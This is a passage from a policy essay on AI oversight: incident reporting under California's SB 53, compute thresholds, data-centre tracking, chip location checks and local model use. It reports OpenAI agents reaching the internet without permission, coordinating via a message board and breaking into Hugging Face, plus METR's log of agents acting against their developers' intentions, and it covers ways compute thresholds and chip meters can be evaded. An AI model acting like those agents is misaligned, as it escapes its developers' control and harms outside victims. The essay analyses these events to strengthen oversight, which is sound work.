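The near-miss rule, combined with coverage of training, would have made the biggest difference in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI might have had to report in May, before anyone outside the company was harmed, that agents were reaching the internet without permission. But the rule would have worked only if the team that saw the behaviour had recognised it as a near miss. A useful rule would therefore have to describe specific events ("a model reaches a network that its developer has closed to it") rather than leave the company to judge their importance.

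Officials would also receive many more reports. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has documented dozens of incidents in which agents acted against their developers' or users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate only the most serious in depth. This seems a sensible way to keep the volume manageable, although someone outside the company may need to review the log to make sure the company investigates the right incidents.

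The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how much investigators' findings depend on the terms they work under. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study its agents' behaviour. METR and Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days and looked mostly at the period from 7 to 13 July. They wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) puts their analysis at 91 pages, compared with 37 for OpenAI's own report, so they learned a good deal. But OpenAI had asked them to examine only that week. That left out the warnings of late May and the company's failure to act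 on them, which a government investigator would presumably have wanted to examine first.

Record-keeping also has practical value. When OpenAI rebuilt the crashed server in July, it erased the agents' message board before the people in charge understood what it was. The company could still reconstruct much of what happened from stored records of the agents' reasoning and actions. Another developer might not have kept these records, and without them neither the company nor an investigator could have explained why the agents behaved as they did.

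A way to trace agents would have helped the victim most. Hugging Face detected and stopped the break-in itself, but for at least five days it couldn't tell the police whose agent was responsible. A victim's report doesn't depend on the developer's honesty, much as third-party reporting in taxation doesn't depend on the taxpayer's. But it reaches the right developer only if the agent carries identification or leaves a trail, and it comes only after the agent has entered someone else's system.

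### Employees as a source

Employees can report problems that people outside the company cannot see. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favours stronger AI rules, argues that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. If so, enforcement depends heavily on which employees feel safe to speak.

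SB 53 protects whistleblowers, but Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. The law exempts employees' reports from public records requests, according to the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*. Kwon and Casper found no whistleblower protection in New York's act, although the public will be able to report incidents there. The European Commission has opened confidential reporting channels for employees and users.

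Whistleblowers are a weaker check than the employers and banks that report to the Danish tax agency. Contacting a regulator could end an engineer's career, so an engineer will probably do it only over something alarming. In the Hugging Face case, the employees who saw the early signs may not have found them alarming. Employees are more likely to reveal a cover-up than a problem that everyone around them considers routine.

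### Using AI to build AI

Internal deployment matters most where companies use AI to develop newer models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has set a goal of "a true automated AI researcher by March of 2028". A company that reached this goal might improve its models much faster than outsiders expected, and it might never sell the model doing the research.

In October 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models, according to *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Choosing what to measure is difficult. The share of code that AI writes is easy to count, but it is only a proxy for AI's contribution to research. AI could write 90 percent of a company's code while people still chose every experiment, or it could choose the experiments and write very little code. More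 useful disclosures would probably describe which decisions a company has handed to AI and how quickly its research is advancing as a result, though officials would find these harder to compare between companies.

### Starting with disclosure

Nobody outside the California government can yet say how many incidents companies have reported under SB 53. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025), and the state will not start publishing anonymised summaries until 2027 (Reason Foundation, *California's AI law works by staying narrow*). The best public evidence about the law's first year is therefore about its influence and design.

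*Trust but Verify* (Carnegie Endowment, November 2026), by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, finds that California's SB 53 has already inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. California still has to make basic choices, including which companies to cover, how detailed their safety plans should be and how to sort through incident reports. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues want the state to build its capacity for independent assessment and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. One of the writers now works for the state office that receives the incident reports, and another has joined Anthropic.

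They base their case for the law on what they call an evidence dilemma. AI changes so fast that a government may lock in a bad rule if it acts early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if it waits. Disclosure gives officials evidence for later rules without committing them to a particular remedy now. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, likewise calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The Reason Foundation, which favours limited government, adds that such a law lets companies experiment and legislators respond to risks that have actually appeared. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes disclosure as a way to gather the information that future policy will need.

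This argument depends on disclosure producing good evidence, and the events of summer 2026 give reasons to doubt that it does. California's law yielded no mandatory report about the year's most prominent AI incident because its reporting threshold was based on the amount of harm. Legislators could fix that by including near misses, but companies' control over what their disclosures mean is harder to correct.

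Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, gives an example from OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, so when it refused during a test of dangerous abilities, the testers could not tell whether it was unable or unwilling to do the task. OpenAI cautiously counted refusals as successes, treating the model as capable, and disclosed that it had done so. Another company could count refusals as failures and report a lower score for an identical model, and an official comparing the two scores would wrongly conclude that the second model was less capable. Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office publish a standard list of such choices, so that every company has to say what it decided at each step.

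California is already moving beyond disclosure. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered new safety plans that revived parts of a tougher bill he had vetoed two years earlier, as CalMatters reported in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The state has also passed laws to create a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models and a register of AI auditors. In November the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced further recommendations from a state agency, which had consulted Hadfield and three other experts. The recommendations include state-set safety standards, wider incident reporting, and powers to order an emergency shutdown and to limit AI that designs its own successors.

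The agency also recommends independent testing during training and development as well as after release. Of its proposals, this one would do the most to address the circular problem that Kwon and Casper describe, because an outside tester could find an internal model that the company had not thought worth reporting. The tester would need to be free to choose what to examine, which METR and Redwood Research were not.

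## Is computing power a reliable thing to count?

California, New York and the European Union all use training compute to decide which models and developers are subject to the heaviest duties. Compute, like windows, is a proxy. Legislators worry about what a model can do, but nobody can test that before the model exists. Compute can be counted earlier, because the developer has to buy or rent the machines before training the model.

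*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists three properties that make compute attractive to regulators. It is detectable, because a large training run needs buildings full of machines and a lot of electricity. It is excludable, because a government can keep chips from a buyer, as US export controls do. It is also quantifiable. Data, algorithms and weights are harder to detect or withhold, because people can copy them. Few companies make the chips. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, made over 90 percent of the world's advanced semiconductors as of 2023. A government that wants to track the chips can therefore start with a few factories.

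### Working out the total

The usual estimate of training compute needs only two numbers: $N$, the number of weights, and $D$, the number of *tokens* (words or pieces of words) that the model works through in training. As Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, explain, running the network forward on one token takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. Working backward to find out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as many. That makes six operations per weight per token, so the total is

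$$C \approx 6ND.$$

Suppose that Heron, the invented company Alder's model, has 400 billion weights and trains on 15 trillion tokens. Then

$$C \approx 6 \times (4\times10^{11}) \times (1.5\times10^{13}) = 3.6\times10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

EU law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP has "high impact capabilities", so Heron would fall under its rules for the most powerful models. California and New York set their threshold at $10^{26}$ FLOP, nearly three times Heron's total. Alder would not count as a frontier developer there unless it had trained another model above that threshold.

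The estimate is lower for a "mixture of experts", a design that sends each token through only some of the weights. If Heron used a tenth of its weights on each token, $N$ would be 40 billion and the total $3.6\times10^{24}$, below even the EU line, although the finished file would be the same size. Officials could count the weights in a published model, but they would have to take Alder's word for the number of tokens. Ansari finds that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on developers' self-reported figures, and that none has an independent technical way to verify them.

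In California and New York, the full set of duties also depends on the $500 million revenue test, which spares university groups and small companies. Revenue is easier to verify than compute because accountants and tax officials already check it, but it doesn't measure how dangerous a model is. A start-up that spent its investors' money on the most capable model in the world and sold almost nothing would have only the lighter duties, as would a company that kept its best model for its own research and had little else to sell.

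### How the proxy drifts

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of two to six each year. If an ability takes $10^{26}$ FLOP today, it will take $10^{25}$ after about 3.3 years at the slower rate and 1.3 years at the faster one. The range is wide because researchers have to infer the gains from models that differ in many ways. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) checked its own estimate by looking for models that matched earlier ones with less compute, but had too little data to tell whether the gains depend on a model's size.

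Meanwhile, the largest training runs have grown by a factor of four or five each year. A fixed threshold therefore catches more and more models that are unremarkable by current standards, while missing a growing number that would have alarmed the legislators who set it. Ansari cites a proposal by Erben and colleagues to raise the EU threshold to $10^{26}$, which would catch fewer unremarkable models but miss more of the alarming ones. Lowering the threshold would do the reverse, and Ansari cites a warning from Puri that a threshold low enough to stop attacks using very small models would disrupt a lot of harmless academic and business work.

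Developers can also train a model on the outputs of a more capable one, a technique called *distillation*. The smaller model, the "student", gains much of the larger model's ability with far less compute. Pistillo and Villalobos, whom Ansari cites, describe a developer that trains a "teacher" above the threshold, never releases it, and sells a student below the threshold. California's definition partly covers this case, because it applies to any company that trains a model above the threshold, whether or not it releases the model. The definition doesn't cover a company that trains a student on the outputs of another company's model, because the student's developer didn't train the teacher.

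The third source of drift is inference. A model can often do better on a hard problem if it reasons for longer, or makes many attempts and picks the best. An early example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing system. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues point out that its trained network was much weaker alone than when it also searched through possible moves during play. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a second paper published in September, gives the example of an ability that takes $10^{26}$ FLOP of training if the model answers in one pass, but only $10^{24}$ if it can sample repeatedly or reason at length. These figures are illustrative rather than measured, but a gap that large would put the model with less training well under every current threshold. The paper found that the EU rules, the UK's plans and a revoked US order all leave inference out.

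Adding inference to the total would not easily fix the problem. Inference takes about two operations per weight per token and training takes six, so inference compute overtakes training compute once a model has processed three times as many tokens as it trained on, which for Heron would be 45 trillion. A popular homework helper might reach that number quickly without any single answer being difficult, while someone who used a thousandth as much compute on one dangerous problem might learn something new. The relevant quantity is the compute used for each answer, which nobody knows when training ends.

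### Are developers stopping just short?

There is no good evidence so far that AI developers keep their models just below the compute thresholds, as householders once kept their houses below ten windows. They may have a motive, because passing $10^{25}$ FLOP brings a set of duties all at once. But this would be hard to detect, because far fewer models come near the thresholds than there were houses to count, many developers don't publish their compute, and outside estimates that might be off by a factor of two are too imprecise to reveal a cluster at 95 percent of a threshold.

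The incentive also differs between companies. The leading developers increase their compute several times over each year, and they would lose far more by holding a model back than by doing the paperwork. Bunching is more likely among companies that could do almost as well with slightly less compute, such as one planning a run of $1.1\times10^{25}$ FLOP for the European market.

### Counting fans from above

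The buildings are easier to check than the totals. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tracks 96 AI data centres with a combined capacity of 15.1 gigawatts for computing equipment. Including cooling and other overheads, they could draw 19.6 gigawatts, compared with New York City's peak demand of 11 gigawatts. The largest by power, at a little over 1 gigawatt, is a site in Indiana that Amazon owns and Anthropic uses.

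Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the organisation estimates compute from a photograph. Analysts look for rows of cooling units with fans, backup generators and an electrical substation, which distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. They count the cooling units and measure the fans to estimate how much heat the building can shed, and so how much power its computers can use. Then they divide by the power each chip needs to get the number of chips, usually guessing the type of chip from what the owner is known to have bought. At a Google site in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the site gave almost exactly the same capacity, expressed in gallons of water per minute.

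Permits are a form of third-party reporting that was not designed for AI. A data centre in the United States normally needs an air-quality permit for its diesel generators, and the application often lists their number and power. Analysts can also check permits and satellite images against each other, since plans go out of date and a new image shows what the company has actually installed.

Epoch AI estimates that its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80 percent of the time. For an estimate of 300 megawatts, that is a range of about 214 to 420. Converting power to a number of chips adds more error. Misidentifying cooling equipment can cause larger errors. When analysts mistook the condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, they got 1.5 gigawatts, which was impossible for a building of that size. Many Amazon buildings have no obvious fans outside, so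 estimating power from cooling equipment doesn't work on them.

Outside observers have already found discrepancies between what companies announced or had permits for and what was on their sites. The Federation of American Scientists study *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares announcements about a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with images of the site. On 21 April 2025 the builder announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the steel appears to have been nearing completion only around August. In Memphis, xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs from an aeroplane showed 35. The company began removing the extra ones after residents complained, and a satellite image from October 2025 showed 12.

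Epoch AI compared its list with chip sales and estimates that the list covers 46 percent of the world's AI compute, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 percent. Nuclear inspectors learned to make this kind of check after Iraq. Most of the unlisted chips are probably in ordinary data centres that Epoch, a small research group, hasn't got to yet, particularly outside the United States. A government with access to tax, customs and electricity records could presumably find many of them.

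Even a complete list of buildings wouldn't show which models had crossed a computing threshold. Epoch AI measures sites in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match their computing power. Each H100 can do about $2\times10^{15}$ operations a second in the low-precision arithmetic that developers use for training. If chips average a third of that speed, about 2,000 of them could pass the EU's threshold in three months, and about 20,000 could pass California's. Judging by OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, 20,000 chips would need around 16 megawatts. The FAS study concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts because smaller ones are harder to recognise. Developers can also divide training among several smaller sites, which would make it even harder to detect, although Ansari reports that it is unclear whether this approach can keep up with the most advanced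 models.

At the other extreme, the Abilene site has the equivalent of about a million H100s and could do $10^{26}$ operations in under two days. Someone looking at it from above can tell that its users could train very large models, but not whether they are training one, answering customers' questions or doing both. Epoch AI often doesn't know who the users are, because the rental agreements are secret.

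### Checking where a chip is

Since buildings reveal so little about use, some proposals turn to the chips themselves. The simplest would check where a chip is. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the main method. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, which replies with proof of its identity that other chips can't forge. Nothing travels faster than light, so the time the reply takes sets a limit on the distance. With $c$ as the speed of light and $t$ as the time for the round trip,

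$$d \le \frac{ct}{2}.$$

Suppose a chip is meant to be in Malaysia, and a server in Singapore gets a reply from it after 4 milliseconds. The chip must be within 600 kilometres of the server, so it can't be in mainland China. A slow reply can only raise a suspicion that the chip isn't where it should be, because the network might just be busy.

Chip tracking has moved from proposal to use within a year. In March 2026 the US chip industry's association called compulsory tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsored a bill to require it, recalled Nvidia's own staff saying privately that of course they could do it. By then Nvidia had announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips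 across data centres. On 30 November 2026 it made the software compulsory for newer cloud companies outside the United States. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* reports that the system covers more than 100,000 chips and relies partly on signal delays, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, adds that Nvidia will send inspectors to check in person. For comparison, xAI's Colossus site alone had about 200,000 chips.

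Nvidia makes its checks a condition of sale, but a law would go further. The Chip Security Act, which a House committee approved in March 2026, is mainly a response to chip smuggling. It would require exported chips to have some means of verifying that they haven't gone to a forbidden destination. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would accept signals to landmark servers, on-site audits, or a US company's own certificate that it can account for its chips. These differ greatly in strength, since the certificate is another form of self-reporting. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a writer without legal training, points out that the bill calls the audits "periodic", and a company that knows when inspectors are coming can move things beforehand. The early nuclear inspections in Iraq had the same weakness. In mid-November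 Congress was still negotiating whether to include the bill in its annual defence act.

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from Georgetown University, concludes that location checks would help enforcement by producing leads and making smuggling more expensive, but that policymakers have paid too little attention to the checks' shortcomings. Its preferred method is to have chips send signals to landmark servers, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. It also recommends making one body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several changes of owner. Otherwise an inspector could confirm that a chip was in Singapore without knowing whether it was supposed to be there.

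Even a correct location doesn't show who is using a chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that might be serving an American company's customers or might be part of a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. The article also expresses doubt that tracking is feasible at scale. Nvidia's system has now made that doubt harder to defend, but the point about use still holds.

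### Checking what a chip is doing

To verify a compute total, officials would need to know what the chips had run. *Attestation* is a chip's signed statement of what software it is running. It lets an outsider verify a claim without seeing the model or its data. Ansari rated twenty hardware mechanisms by how close they were to being used. The table lists eight of them, with the location entry updated for Nvidia's new requirement.

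| Mechanism | What officials could learn | Exists or only designed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing records | Who rented how many chips, and for how long | Exists | Misses machines that developers own |
| Software that recognises training from power and network use | Whether a cluster is training a model | Exists | Nobody has tested it properly against deliberate disguise |
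| Inspections | What is in the building | Exists | Takes many staff and can't be continuous |
| Location checks | Which region a chip is in | In use since 2026 | Doesn't show who uses the chip |
| Attestation | What code a chip ran | Exists for single chips | Large training runs need thousands working together |
| Proof of training | Whether a declared training run really produced the model | Early research | No secure and efficient method yet |
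| On-chip compute meter | How many operations a chip has done | Designed | No working prototype |
| Shared approval of training runs | Whether all parties had agreed to a run | Concept | No prototype or agreed rules |

Existing mechanisms mostly show who has chips and roughly how busy they are. Mechanisms for verifying a declared total are still only designs, and that gap matters most for a threshold. H100 chips have counters that record operations, but Nvidia built them to help engineers find faults, and a chip's owner can access them through its built-in software. A meter that a regulator could trust would have to resist an owner's attempts to lower its reading.

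The monitoring hardware would not have to be unbreakable. A well-equipped government could alter one chip in a laboratory, but altering thousands would be prohibitively expensive. Ansari therefore suggests using hardware that shows signs of tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, and checking a sample. Buyers may still refuse to trust chips that report to someone else.

Time is the larger obstacle. Ansari cites an estimate that an on-chip meter would take eighteen months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Even on the shorter schedule of five and a half years, and with the slowest estimate of algorithmic progress, the compute needed for a given ability would fall by a factor of about 45 ($2^{5.5}$). Chip-making might also have spread by then to countries that wouldn't install the meters, though this seems slow so far. Epoch AI projects that Huawei's output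 in 2028 would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's even if it smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable high-speed memory.

### Deciding where to look

The best argument for compute thresholds is about timing, and it holds even if compute doesn't measure danger. A developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, so officials can ask questions while there is still time to change the plan. Tests of a model's abilities come later and can miss dangers that nobody thought to test for. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which favours the power to pause AI development, calls compute a "pragmatic, albeit indirect" proxy. Ansari's September paper similarly concludes that thresholds are useful for initial screening but inadequate as a whole system of regulation.

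Sara Hooker, whom both of Ansari's papers cite, argues that the relationship between compute and risk is so uncertain and changes so quickly that fixed thresholds will probably fail. This is a strong objection to a law that treats every model above the threshold as dangerous and every model below it as safe. It is a weaker objection to a threshold that only decides which developers officials question first, especially if officials can change it. In the EU, the Commission may change the threshold and add other criteria without a full vote of Parliament.

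If a harmless model is above the compute threshold, its developer has to do some unnecessary tests and paperwork, but if a dangerous model is below it, officials may not look at the model at all. A regulator that uses compute as a first filter therefore needs other grounds for reviewing models below the threshold, such as an alarming test result or a reported incident.

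## How does AI use escape view when models run on private machines?

Officials can learn something from chips and data centres about who trains large models, but much less about who uses them, because running a finished model takes far less hardware than training it. A hospital that has downloaded Heron, a model from the fictional company Alder, can use it without anyone outside the hospital knowing.

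### One request, hosted and local

Suppose a doctor at the hospital asks Heron to turn a patient's notes into a discharge letter. The table compares the traces this request leaves in the two cases.

| Trace | Alder hosts Heron | The hospital runs Heron |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Alder knows which customer sent the request | None outside the hospital |
| Payment | Alder bills the hospital for use | The hospital paid once, for the machine |
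| Log | Alder can store the time, the notes and the letter | Exists only if the hospital keeps one |
| Safety filter | Alder's software can block a request or alert staff | Only the refusals that Alder trained into the model |

The hospital may well keep a log, and a health inspector could ask to see it. Someone who runs Heron at home has no inspector and little reason to keep records. With a local model, no third party could report on the user. Alder can update its filter when it discovers a new kind of misuse, but it can't update a copy on somebody else's machine. The owner of that copy may also be able to train the refusals away.

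### What fits on a desk

The main limit on local use is memory. As VentureBeat explains, a very large model has to fit entirely into a machine's memory to run, however fast the processor is. With $N$ weights stored at $b$ bits each, and eight bits to a byte, the memory needed is

$$\text{bytes} = \frac{N \times b}{8}.$$

A model with 70 billion weights needs 140 gigabytes (GB) of memory at 16 bits per weight. Rounding each weight to 4 bits cuts this to 35 GB, usually with some loss of quality. Heron, with 400 billion weights, would need 800 GB at 16 bits or 200 GB at 4 bits, plus some working space for each conversation.

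In August 2026 Apple (2026) announced a desktop computer, the Mac Studio, with up to 512 GB of memory. Heron would easily fit in that memory, although its training compute was more than three times the EU's threshold for the most powerful models. Gear Live gives the starting price as $5,499, without extra memory. NVIDIA makes a smaller desktop machine that runs models of up to 200 billion weights, according to its *DGX Spark* page. It rates a larger one, the DGX Station, for models of up to a trillion weights.

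The largest open-weight models are bigger still. Tunguz (2026) lists two from July 2026, Inkling with 975 billion weights and Kimi K3 with 2.8 trillion. At 4 bits, Inkling needs about 490 GB of memory, which would only just fit on the largest Mac Studio. Kimi K3 needs 1,400 GB, more than any of these machines has. A company could link several machines together to run it, but few households would.

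### How far behind are open models?

Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index and uses it to measure how far the best open-weight models trail the best hosted ones. Between January and May 2026, the average lag was four months, or 8 points on the index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag varies by task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for hacking, as of October 2026, and about seven months for a test that uses photographs of partly built IKEA furniture.

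Government testers have found similar gaps. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, was four to seven months behind in hacking, compared with six to ten months for earlier open models. CAISI, its US counterpart, judged GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

The true gap may be wider. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lag by four to six months on tests with public questions and by eight to ten months on tests with private ones. One likely reason is that developers can tune a model to questions they have seen.

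Models small enough for an ordinary gaming computer are further behind. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a single top gaming graphics card, costing under $2,500, could run models as good as the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier, though the lag in everyday use might be somewhat longer. If the estimate still holds, an ability that first appeared in a hosted model in December 2026 would reach gaming computers between June and December 2027.

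People can run more capable AI on private machines even if nobody buys a new computer. In *The LLM Time Machine*, jhammant tested models from different dates on the same laptop with 128 GB of memory. The best model it could run in September 2024 had 72 billion weights and scored 71 percent on a broad knowledge test. The best one in April 2026 had 27 billion weights, scored 86 percent and produced text almost three times as fast. These are one person's measurements on a public test, but they suggest that counting machines sold would understate the growth in what people can do with them.

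### Why people run models themselves

Most reasons for running models on private machines are unrelated to avoiding oversight. A hospital or law firm must keep its records confidential, and a local model lets its staff use AI without sending those records to another company. NVIDIA advertises data security as a benefit of the DGX Station. Heavy users may also save money. Gear Live points out that buying a machine pays off for someone who runs models constantly, while a subscription is better for someone who uses a model twice a week.

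Local models can also be more dependable. They work without an internet connection, don't change unless the owner changes them, and remain available if the developer withdraws the product. Customers of Anthropic's Fable 5 had no such protection when the US government suspended it. Open-weight models can also be used for defense. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Officials who treated local use as suspicious in itself would probably spend most of their time investigating people with ordinary reasons for it.

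### What officials can still see and require

Local use leaves some evidence. Download sites can count how often people download a model, but a hospital can copy one download to every ward, and many people hardly use the models they download. Sales of computers with a lot of memory show where local use is possible, but film editors buy the same computers. Victims notice some of the harm, such as a computer break-in, but usually can't tell which model the attacker used. This evidence might support a rough estimate of how much local use there is, without identifying the users.

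Commercial hosts are a better source of information. Many people who use an open-weight model pay a cloud company to run it, and that company has an account and a payment record for each of them. Low prices encourage people to use these hosts. Tunguz calculated in July 2026 that the typical leading open model cost about 15 percent less to use than GPT-5.2, and the cheapest about 90 percent less.

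Ansari's September 2026 taxonomy covers twenty ways to monitor inference, verify claims about it or enforce limits on it. Fifteen rely on technology that at least one major company already uses commercially. That shows only that the technology exists, and it might not satisfy a regulator or withstand someone trying to defeat it. The methods work against an ordinary user when the host cooperates, but none is adequate against a host with the resources of a state. The evidence comes from four commercial providers, and Ansari treats local use as a limit on what the methods can cover.

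The most feasible rules therefore apply to commercial hosts. A government could require them to keep logs for a fixed period, report serious misuse and verify the identity of their heaviest customers. Ansari cites a proposal by Egan and Heim for identity checks on companies that rent large amounts of compute to develop advanced AI. Such customers are few and easy to identify, whereas inference involves huge numbers of small requests, many sent by software. A rule for heavy users would also encourage some of them to split their use across several accounts.

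Reading people's requests is far more intrusive than counting chips, and the law on it is less developed than the technology. Strict rules for hosts could also push some users to private machines. Monitoring those machines directly would mean putting government software on people's computers, which would be harder to justify than the hearth tax inspections that English householders resented. Hospitals, banks and other supervised organisations are easier to oversee because their existing regulators could ask which models they run, wherever the machines are. US policy has so far concentrated on hosted models. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing new models doesn't yet cover open-weight ones.

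### Do the most consequential uses need a data centre?

If the AI uses that most concern governments depend on large hosts, governments could watch those hosts and mostly ignore private machines. There is a good case that these uses do. The most capable models are available only from their developers, and the extra reasoning that improves a model's answers takes a lot of compute. The laptop in jhammant's test produced 22 tokens a second, or about 1.9 million a day. At that rate, a research problem that needed a billion tokens of reasoning would take 17 months, while a data centre could divide the work among thousands of chips. A company that wanted to automate its AI research would therefore need a data centre.

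Some serious uses need much less. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes. It did this for six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and other tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so quickly. Whether a model can cause a particular harm depends on its own abilities, even when a better model exists.

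The objection therefore holds for the newest abilities, but only for a while. When testers find a dangerous ability in a hosted model, the government may have four to ten months before an open-weight model matches it. Officials could use that time to warn likely victims and get software fixed, which would help even if they never learned who was running the open model.

### Workers who don't mention AI

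People can also hide their use of hosted AI by not mentioning it. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed more than 32,000 workers in 47 countries. Of those who used AI at work, 57 percent admitted to using it in ways that weren't transparent, such as presenting its output as their own or avoiding revealing that they had used it. According to the full report, from the University of Melbourne and KPMG, 70 percent used free public tools and 42 percent used tools from their employer. When an employee uses a free chatbot without telling anyone, the AI company has a record of the request but the employer doesn't.

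Bans may do little to prevent misuse. In organisations that banned generative AI, 67 percent of workers who used AI reported breaking rules or uploading sensitive material, compared with 56 percent where a policy guided its use and 33 percent where there was no policy. This doesn't show that bans cause misuse, because workers can break a rule only if there is one, and an employer may have banned AI because staff were already careless.

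In a six-country survey by the software company Ivanti, 32 percent of workers said they kept their AI use secret from their employer, and 36 percent of those workers said they liked having a "secret advantage" (eMarketer's *AI at work*). A survey of 2,037 US workers by WalkMe, another software company, found that the share who admitted passing off AI work as their own fell from 48.7 percent in 2025 to 32.5 percent in 2026 (Fortune's *Workers are lying less about AI*, 2026). The drop might mean that fewer workers do this, or that fewer admit it in surveys.

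In *Underreporting of AI use*, Alex Kale, Yier Ling and Alex Imas tried to measure that second kind of dishonesty by asking 338 university students about their own AI use and their peers'. About 60 percent said they used AI, but students estimated that about 90 percent of their peers did (University of Chicago's *Are Students Hiding Their AI Use?*). The two figures should roughly match because they describe the same student body. In a second survey, students mostly attributed the gap to shame and the fear of seeming incompetent. But KQED notes that students may also overestimate their peers' use, so the true figure could be anywhere between the two.

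### How many businesses use AI?

Official statistics on AI use depend heavily on how the survey question is worded. Until October 2025 the US Census Bureau asked businesses whether they had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". In November it began asking about "any of its business functions". The measured rate rose from 10 percent in September to 17.3 percent, according to the Economic Innovation Group. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* quotes the bureau's reasons for the change. Some respondents didn't think of their business as producing goods or services, and others answered no but said in interviews that they were using AI. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports a rate of 19.8 percent by early May 2026.

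Before the Census Bureau changed its question, it found AI use in only 5 to 7 percent of firms, while surveys of workers found that 35 to 40 percent used AI on the job. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) concludes that most of this gap came from the wording of the Census question, which leaves less of it to be explained by employees using AI secretly. In Europe, five times as many firms use AI for any purpose as use it for production. Applying the European pattern to the US figure of 7 percent in early 2025 gives an estimate of 34 percent. Answers to the new question still put the share at only about half that, perhaps because the European survey lists eight kinds of AI, which reminds firms of uses they would otherwise forget.

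Survey results also depend on whether they count firms or workers. If one firm with 500 employees uses AI and nine firms with five employees each don't, 10 percent of firms use AI, but the firm that does employs 92 percent of the workers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18 percent of US firms used AI in a business function, or 32 percent when firms were weighted by number of employees. In 23 percent of firms, workers used AI for their tasks, sometimes without the firm having formally adopted it. Even that figure leaves out any use that the person who filled in the form didn't know about. Non-response is another weakness. Only around 10 percent of businesses replied to an earlier round of the survey's AI questions, according to slides from the National Academies.

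The companies that host AI models have the most detailed data on their use. People may report in a survey that they use AI for writing, but a host can break that use down by type of writing, industry and day. The host also decides how much of this data to publish. A statistics office could ask hosts for monthly totals by industry and task, without names or the text of any request. It would still need surveys to learn about use on private machines, which hosts can't see.

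## Can a register keep track of modified models?

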